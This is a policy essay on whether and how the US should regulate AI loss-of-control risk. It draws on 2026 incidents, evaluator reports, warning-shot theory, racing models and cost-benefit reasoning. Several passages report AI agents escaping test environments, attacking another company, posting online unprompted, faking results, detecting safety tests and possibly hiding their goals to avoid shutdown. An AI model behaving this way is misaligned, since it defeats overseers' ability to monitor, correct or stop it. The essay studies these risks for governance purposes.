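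Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed also differed. In the public version, from August, Anthropic stated that AI was accelerating the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic added that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor. METR, which had access to the private version, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

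The November redactions are harder to judge. Anthropic did let METR disclose that evidence had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. Its stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason not to publish the information, since publication might increase the danger, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a government office that could examine it and keep it secret.

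### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

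According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on commitments across companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

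OpenAI said an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the conduct a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

Without those details, an outsider cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, and evaluators like METR agree to confidentiality terms themselves. But OpenAI also decides what its employees may tell the people checking its work, and an employee who is unsure what is allowed has good reason to say less. The dispute did not end METR's work with the company, since the study of OpenAI's monitoring came out two weeks later.

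### Can the circle be broken without a regulator?

Some evidence can be gathered without a regulator. Voluntary testing has already uncovered one incident, the Claude Mythos 5 case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August and Anthropic confirmed.

Independent evaluators have probably produced the most evidence. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set a goal of regularly assessing loss-of-control risk across the industry, in partnership with the companies. A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their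 users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Companies have also volunteered unflattering facts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credited Anthropic with disclosing much that it did not have to. For example, Anthropic's August report described a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

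All of this depends on the companies' consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the companies, which METR itself acknowledges. Amodei has promised to give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR wants more access than it has now, including the ability to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data.

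The other routes have added less to the public record. The OpenAI researchers' letter revealed more about the company's treatment of its staff than about its models. California's whistleblower protections may not cover conversations with a private evaluator.

Litigation can force companies to hand over internal documents. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto, as an example of how a company's records of a danger can help defeat the company in court. They also quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, so the prospect of a lawsuit can lead companies to record less. A legal requirement to document dangers would remove that choice. Lawsuits can also be slow. Tobacco companies' internal files came out in bulk only in the 1990s, decades after the science on smoking was clear.

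An insurer could demand evidence about containment before agreeing to cover a developer. The evidence would help the insurer set a price, but the insurer would have little reason to publish it. The detailed accounts of the summer's incidents came from the companies, a victim and outside testers, not from courts or insurers.

State law is the most promising alternative to a federal regulator because it is compulsory. Its current thresholds are poorly suited to incidents like July's. California could drop the injury requirement and let its reporting office demand the records behind each report, and Congress could set up similar reporting nationally through an existing agency. Either change would give officials evidence they now get only when a company agrees to share it, and neither requires the power to halt a model.

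## Warning shots and agreed triggers as reasons to act

People can accept that companies hold most of the evidence about their models and still prefer to wait for a warning shot, a limited incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. They expect a dangerous trend to eventually produce an incident that nobody can hide, after which Congress can name a regulator with a better idea of what that regulator should do.

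A warning shot is different from what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called a fire alarm in a 2017 essay. He drew on an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. About 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two other people in the room ignored it. According to Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

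*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an unsigned explainer about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), suggests that an AI trying to break out of a laboratory could be a warning shot. It says an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could be a fire alarm, but only if people had agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. Yudkowsky argued that no such agreement exists and that none is likely until very late. AI systems have since passed several proposed markers without setting off a general alarm.

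Political scientists have a third term, the focusing event. Thomas Birkland uses it for a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time, and that pushes a problem up the political agenda. The term can include a disaster that kills thousands, which comes too late to be a warning, but it excludes a warning shot that only a few specialists hear about. John Kingdon described the "policy window" that may follow a focusing event, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.

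Waiting for a warning shot works only if a warning comes, comes early enough, gets recognised and leads to the right response.

### Will a warning come in time?

Several warning shots came in 2026. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, applied the term to OpenAI's case within a week of the company's disclosure. Less capable models usually come before more capable ones, and several companies are building them, so it would be a little surprising if no failure came to light before a disaster.

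But the most dangerous systems may be the least likely to give a warning. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told a Senate hearing on 30 September that models are getting better at noticing safety tests, and warned that capable, misaligned agents could one day hide their goals to avoid being caught or shut down (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

Companies may also keep warnings to themselves. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who pointed out that companies face more pressure to disclose an incident when it harms an outsider. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while" internally. Waiting for a public warning therefore mostly means waiting for an incident that harms outsiders, and may mean missing earlier, safer ones.

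Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how fast AI improves and how long government takes to respond. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no law in response, so a warning would have to come at least that long before the danger. At the hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project predicted swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. In an essay quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky expected that people would not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

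### The warnings that drew little reaction

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (Mittelsteadt, 2026) lists several incidents from the nine months before July that might have alarmed Washington but drew much less reaction than July's did.

| Incident | How it became public | What happened | Reaction in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, a Chinese state hacking group | Anthropic report, November 2025 | Claude Code did 80–90% of the work in several successful operations | A hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
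| Mexican government breaches | Reports from lesser-known security firms, 2026 | Attackers used Claude and ChatGPT against nine agencies | Very little |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A 244-page system card (a developer's safety report on a model), April 2026 | The model escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages | Alarm about its hacking ability, but little about the escape |
| JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker | Report by the security firm Sysdig, July 2026 | AI ran the attack from start to finish | Very little |
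| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both companies, July 2026 | Agents escaped a test and attacked another company | Letters, hearings, bills and the Accord |

The Mexican breaches did far more damage than the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers took hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence, and gained administrative control of the state of Jalisco's IT infrastructure. Yet Washington responded less strongly to the Mexican breaches, which is some evidence against the view that demonstrated harm is enough to produce action, although the response may have been weaker because the victims were abroad.

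Still, a person was in charge in most of these cases. Officials could reasonably have treated the Chinese and Mexican operations as crimes committed with a new tool rather than as warnings about loss of control. One part of the Mexican case is harder to classify, because the model was serving its user but went further than the user had asked. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, found that Claude had identified a water utility's physical control systems as a valuable target and worked out a route to them, although the attackers had not planned to attack those systems.

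The April system card for Mythos Preview is the clearest missed warning. The model escaped on instruction, but then posted on public websites without being told to. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how the model's skill at hacking alarmed national security officials and financial regulators, and how the administration's hands-off approach began to change. Trump's June order followed, but it left out loss of control.

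### Why July was different

Mittelsteadt suggests that July's incident drew attention partly because it made a good story and because of who reported it. OpenAI and Anthropic have authority, and they stressed that their incidents mattered. By contrast, the JadePuffer report reached only a few specialist outlets, and Anthropic never issued a dedicated public alert about the Mexican breaches.

This explains those two cases well, but it explains the response to the Chinese espionage campaign less well. Anthropic disclosed the campaign itself, and the dramatic story made front pages, yet policymakers in Washington had largely turned to other issues within a few months.

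There are other explanations. Mittelsteadt mentions in a footnote that OpenAI's model found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which made the attack more serious than Anthropic's cases. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune that the incident might not have prompted regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. Similar news from Anthropic and Meta also soon followed, so the subject was less likely to fade from attention.

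The policy window may also have begun to open before OpenAI's disclosure. On 16 July, five days earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI. Much of the FRONTIER Act had appeared in a discussion draft in June, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is older still. This looks like the pattern Kingdon described, in which advocates keep a proposal ready until a suitable problem arises. By 9 September, Lehane (2026) was using Kingdon's term on OpenAI's behalf, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, to call for mandatory national safety requirements.

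One summer is too little evidence to separate these causes. But if accumulation and timing mattered as much as the incident, a similar attack in a quieter year might have passed without much notice. Mittelsteadt concludes that people have to engineer warning shots by building systems for finding important incidents and explaining them to decision-makers, and someone would have to run those systems.

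### What Washington did about it

On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Hawley chaired the hearing on 30 September, and he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents are responsible for hacking.

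Solender linked several new bipartisan efforts in September to a second cause, public warnings that month from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

None of this had become federal law by early December. The three state laws on frontier developers all took shape before the attack. The main federal results are the Accord, which the companies signed 10 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Super Intelligence Force. The executive branch moved quickly, but neither step has the force of a statute.

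Solender noted that the two parties cooperate most often in times of crisis. The Congress that followed the January 6 attack and the first year of the COVID pandemic passed large infrastructure and semiconductor bills, as well as the first major gun safety law in decades. But a crisis does not guarantee agreement. Two weeks before the Accord, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation.

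The summer's warnings did some of what people who favour waiting had hoped, though they have not yet led the United States to name a regulator. They made loss of control a respectable subject in Washington, where, as the policy expert Peter Wallich told Fortune, people had often dismissed misalignment as science fiction.

### A model in which warnings do not slow a race

Even a warning that everybody recognises might not slow the companies and countries racing to build advanced AI. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical argument for this. Two identical players are each deciding whether to deploy a very powerful system first. The model uses five quantities:

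- V is the value of the system if it turns out to be safe.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the follower, the player who did not deploy first. Tan assumes it is close to zero.
- π is the probability that the system is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research.
- D is the cost to each player if the system is unsafe and causes a catastrophe.
- I is what the leader, the first player to deploy, spends on deployment.

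The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both because an unsafe system harms both players, whoever deployed it, so it doesn't affect whether a player would rather lead or follow. A player would rather lead once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π).

A player with no rival would be more careful. Deployment would be worthwhile only if its expected value also covered the expected harm from a catastrophe, so V would have to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

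Suppose S is 0, I is 1, π is one half and D is 10. Each player will race to deploy once the system is worth more than 2, although deployment makes sense on its own terms only above 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Now suppose a warning shot convinces both players that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, which raises D to 20. The upper threshold rises from 12 to 22, but the players will still race once the system is worth more than 2.

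The warning can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because a worse catastrophe gives each a stronger reason to win. In the example, with D at 10, a player who thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45% chance would start racing at 1 instead of 2.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the follower could expect 40% of the value instead of nothing, the players in the first example would not race until the system was worth 10. Coming second is evidently worth something today, since several companies sell frontier models of similar quality. However, Tan is describing a future system that would give its owner dominance over everyone else.

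Tan also assumes that a warning is evidence about how bad a catastrophe would be. July's incident was mostly evidence about how likely models are to misbehave, which would lower π. If π falls from one half to one quarter in the first example, the racing point rises from 2 to 4. In that case the warning does delay deployment, but by much less than the danger would justify, because a player with no rival would now wait until 34.

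The players also cannot agree to wait. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the risk from misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started to race.

Companies have slowed down briefly. Altman said that the July breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped a training environment. But some employees doubt that the companies can keep this up alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by 29 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to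 help build the tools for a slowdown.

Tan's one exception is that a warning shot can work if it leads regulators to change what the players stand to gain or lose. For example, a developer might have to deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the winner-takes-all version of the model, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes this is impossible for global ruin, but smaller deposits would still help. Somebody would have to hold the money and decide who may issue certificates, so the model supports having a public body ready when a warning comes more than it supports ignoring warnings.

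### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that sets off a predetermined policy response when it is met. Triggers are an attempt to build the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought was missing, a signal whose meaning people agree on before they hear it.

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of agreed triggers in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, which called them "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

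Triggers appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because neither side has to persuade the other about probabilities. Someone who thinks a capability is decades away can accept a burdensome response to it, since they don't expect the response to take effect for years. Someone who expects the capability next year gets a commitment before the pressure to break it becomes intense.

The leading companies have put such thresholds in their safety policies. According to the business blog SmarterX, one of Anthropic's applies if the company's rate of progress doubles. That can be hard to judge from outside. Anthropic's public and private risk reports in August differed, and a reader of the public one would have thought the company further from its threshold than METR did.

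A company can also rewrite its policy as its models approach a threshold. It may have good reasons, since early thresholds were partly guesses, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting the threshold or backing away from its commitment.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed triggers that would apply across companies. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on a measure called perplexity and suggested that developers use it to set common limits. On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

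Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of writing. Better prediction gives a lower score, and lower scores have generally gone with greater ability. Researchers call the underlying quantity pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

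The proposal is incomplete as a trigger. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that did not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

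- Loss misses progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's general measure of capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies could game it. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
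- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that AI's share of the work on new models and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

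These are better measures of what matters for loss of control, but they would be harder to check. An auditor could recalculate a loss score from a model and a fixed set of texts, but judging how much AI has sped up a company's research requires interviews, internal records and a good deal of interpretation. Gaming also becomes a bigger problem if the company being limited produces the figures.

Competitors who agree to hold back their products can also run into antitrust law, and Hawley said at the September hearing that he opposed any exemption for AI companies. A government limit would carry less antitrust risk. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants Congress to legislate testing, audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

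### Who watches the trigger?

Most AI triggers depend on human judgment. Somebody has to choose the test, run it on the right model, decide whether the result meets the condition, and tell whoever must respond. If nobody has that job, a developer's model could meet the condition without anyone outside the company knowing.

The developer can judge whether a trigger has been met, as under today's company policies, but it is then deciding whether to impose a burden on itself. A private evaluator such as METR is more independent but depends on the developer for access. A public official could have a legal right to the information and could compare results across companies.

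Some triggers need almost no monitoring because the events that set them off are hard to hide and easy to verify. In commercial spaceflight, for example, a death or serious injury can allow the government to write passenger safety rules it would otherwise have to postpone. But a trigger like that takes effect only after someone has been hurt, and none of the incidents in the summer of 2026 would have set it off. Earlier triggers depend on information inside companies, so someone has to monitor for them.

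If that watcher is a public official with a formal duty, the government has designated someone for loss of control. The official would have responsibility and perhaps the power to demand information, but not necessarily the power to make rules or stop a model. Someone who wants to wait, but to agree now on what would change our minds, has therefore accepted a modest kind of designation, unless they would trust companies or private evaluators to keep watch.

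A sceptic could object that an official whose office grows when the trigger is met will be too eager to declare it met. An official appointed by a president who opposes regulation might be too slow to do so. Congress could reduce both problems by defining the trigger in law in measurable terms and having someone outside the office confirm that it has been met.

Watching is also not enough if nobody has prepared a response. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development should be built before there is the political will to use them. They think a halt will be necessary, but they say the ability to stop should appeal even to people who doubt that. The same reasoning could apply to a national trigger. Congress could create emergency powers that stay dormant until the condition is met, though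 people who fear their misuse would still object to enacting them.

### Are laws made after a shock badly aimed?

Even if a warning shot leads to a law, the law may be poor. Legislators in a hurry tend to address the last failure and adopt whatever proposals are already available. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress, in its hurry, had adopted old corporate governance proposals that research did not support.

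Some responses to July's incident would leave gaps. A kill switch would not have helped OpenAI during the eight days when it did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Penalties for hacking would miss a model that quietly sabotaged its developer's own safety research. In *Control Failure*, Dillingham warns about the popular idea of requiring a licence before public release, because the models that escaped were inside the company and one had not been released at all. Dillingham wants continuous monitoring of internal models and considers an audit every six months too slow.

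The usual reply is that Congress may not pass any law without a shock. Researchers warned Congress about AI for years, and it passed nothing comparable to the bills now before it. Some of those bills also fit the incident fairly well. For example, the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules and emergency orders would apply to models used only inside a company.

Both sides can use the worry about badly aimed laws. Opponents of acting now can say that Washington is still reacting to the events of July and should let the alarm fade before it writes anything permanent. Supporters can say that July was a small shock and that Congress will legislate under much worse conditions after a large one. The supporters' argument seems stronger for a response plan or a reporting duty, which Congress can easily correct if it gets the first version wrong. The argument for waiting has more force for licensing, where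 a mistake could delay every new model for years.

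## Weighing the cost of acting early against the cost of acting late

Congress could mistakenly create a regulator for a danger that never arrives, or wait too long for better evidence and see the danger arrive first. Economists and legal scholars have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for forests, food and the climate. Their methods cannot establish how likely a loss of control is, but they help to show what a person has to believe to favour acting or waiting.

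### Option value

Option value is the benefit of waiting to learn more before making a choice that is hard to reverse. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Henry in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Arrow and Fisher imagined a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cutting.

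Suppose, using invented numbers, that logging the forest is worth $10 million. In a year, a survey will reveal whether the standing forest is worth $16 million or nothing, with equal probability. The standing forest is worth $8 million on average, so a government that had to make a final decision today should log. If it waits, it can keep the forest if the survey finds it valuable and log it otherwise, for an average of $13 million. Waiting therefore gains $3 million, minus whatever the delay costs.

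Fisher later gave three conditions for option value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible. Licensing for AI models arguably meets all three, because evidence is arriving quickly and a licensing agency would be hard for Congress to abolish. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* recommends that agencies consider how easily they could revoke any new rule and what they might learn by postponing it.

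But a catastrophe is irreversible too. Cass Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) describes such problems as involving "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Judge Richard Posner argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gases would buy an option to stop global warming later at a lower cost. Others used the same option theory to argue for smaller cuts, since nobody can recover the money spent on them.

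Whether to act early or wait depends partly on how fast people learn about the danger and how fast it grows. In a climate model from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon.

It also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the authorities did. Suppose instead that somebody has to pay $1 million for the forest survey. Paying is still worthwhile, because it leaves an average of $12 million. But a government that waits without paying for the survey learns nothing and faces the same decision a year later.

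Some evidence about AI loss of control emerges without anyone requesting it, as it did with the July attack, but companies hold most of the rest. Option value therefore supports postponing licences, but it is a poor reason to postpone an office that would collect this evidence through incident reports.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about businesses adopting AI. A small pilot and waiting both leave the larger decision open, but only the pilot teaches the firm something and builds capability. The paper also cites a warning that a first step counts as an option only if its possible losses are limited and a real decision remains. An office that Congress could never close would fail that test, which is another reason to give the office an expiry date.

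### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard to know when to regulate a technology. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*. By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow because people have built the technology into their work and institutions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes this as a conflict between knowledge and control.

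*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives examples of lawmakers who acted before they knew enough. Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

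Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want government to put off substantive rules but start building its ability to regulate now, because hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. This seems a sensible response to the dilemma, because an office with good information and few powers can teach officials more while control is still possible. It does not remove the dilemma, since someone will eventually have to decide when the office knows enough.

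### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the science is settled. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

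Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a loss of control, but it might also delay a life-saving medicine, so the principle would forbid both advanced AI and the ban.

Sunstein does accept narrower principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later, and that they should take special precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible.

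The usual rule for worst cases is maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who doesn't know the probabilities should take the second. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, limits the rule to cases where reliable probabilities are missing, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser gives up little by avoiding it. The threat must also be realistic.

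Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) applies maximin to AI and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than a flexible, wait-and-see approach. The weak point is the condition that avoiding the worst case must give up little. Sunstein's 2024 essay *‘We simply do not know’* notes that removing AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, money and safety. A society that spent heavily on each of 20 possible catastrophes might also have nothing left for smaller but much more likely harms.

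Naming an official would sacrifice almost none of those gains. Sunstein considers maximin close to trivial in such cases, because anybody would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Maximin therefore supports the steps that sacrifice the least, but it cannot settle the argument about licences, which is over how much the country would lose.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distrusted most attempts to prevent harm in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people usually become safer by making mistakes, recovering and learning from them. According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of his argument, precautions can also backfire, because banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about.

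Trial and error works only if people notice the errors and survive them, and OpenAI did not learn from its warning signs in May. A duty to report incidents would fit Wildavsky's approach, since other developers could learn from one company's mistake. Wildavsky also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where a small error could cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". A permanent loss of control would be such a difficulty, though the incidents of 2026 were not.

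### A break-even calculation

An analyst who cannot estimate a probability can still calculate how high it would have to be for a policy's benefits to equal its costs. According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration used this method for a 2015 food safety rule because food poisoning outbreaks are too sporadic to predict.

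Suppose a loss-of-control disaster would do *D* in damage and, without a regulator, has a chance *p* of happening each year. A regulator that costs *c* a year and cuts that chance by a fraction *r* prevents an average of *p* × *r* × *D* in damage a year. It pays for itself if *p* is greater than *c* / (*rD*).

All the figures below are illustrative. The office costs $100 million a year, the amount the June House draft would have given CAISI. The regime costs $5 billion a year, including lost innovation.

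| Damage (*D*) | Cut in risk (*r*) | Office breaks even at | Regime breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | 1% a year | 50% a year |
| $10 trillion | 10% | 0.01% a year | 0.5% a year |
| $1 billion | 10% | 100% a year | Never |
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% a year | Never |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 100% a year | Never |
| $100 billion | 50% | 0.2% a year | 10% a year |

A 10% cut in the risk of a $100 billion disaster justifies the office if the disaster would otherwise happen at least once a century, and the regime if it would otherwise happen at least every other year. For a $1 billion disaster, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic damage, the same cut justifies even the office only if the disaster would otherwise be certain every year. The case for a $100 million office therefore has to rest on much greater harm than this summer's incidents caused.

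Using the same *r* for both bodies understates the value of the regime, which would presumably reduce the risk by more. Suppose the office cuts the risk by 10% and the regime by 50%. The regime then costs $4.9 billion more for an extra 40 percentage points of risk reduction, and it is worth choosing over the office if the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster exceeds about 12%. Claiming a chance that high is still bold, though far less so than claiming 50%.

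### Can an imagined catastrophe justify any cost?

Critics object that a big enough *D* can justify anything. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, which is low by AI experts' standards. US agencies commonly value a life at $10 million or more, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of at least $3.4 quadrillion. At those values, a body that cut the risk by 10% would be worth more than $16 billion a year, over three times the cost of the regime.

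Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to watch for loss of control, but Congress can't use it to determine how much to spend.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, argues that agencies should quantify catastrophic risks. When the estimates depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, Phillips-Robins wants officials to also explain in words why the policy makes sense. Winter and Bullock add that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can count against regulation too. Advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so a rule that delayed it could lead to an enormous hypothetical loss.

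A stricter test leaves out extinction. If a disaster would do $100 billion in damage, the office is worth its cost only if the annual chance of one is at least 1%, and people can reasonably debate whether it is. The case for the regime depends much more on assuming a larger disaster or a larger *r*.

### What if nobody knows whether the regulator would work?

No country has run a loss-of-control regulator for long enough to measure *r*. One way to estimate it is to multiply the chances that the office learns about a dangerous model in time, that it gets somebody to act, and that the action works. If those chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, *r* is 10%. If the office cannot compel a developer to do anything, the chance of getting somebody to act could be close to zero, and *r* would be too. *r* could even be negative if a weak federal office replaced state reporting laws that worked.

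Rearranging the formula shows how effective the office would have to be to justify its cost. If the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster is 5%, the office pays for itself by cutting that chance by 2%. The Food and Drug Administration's analysis similarly stated how effective its rule would need to be. Officials could also learn something about *r* from drills, such as replaying the events of July and checking whom they would have called and what they could have ordered.

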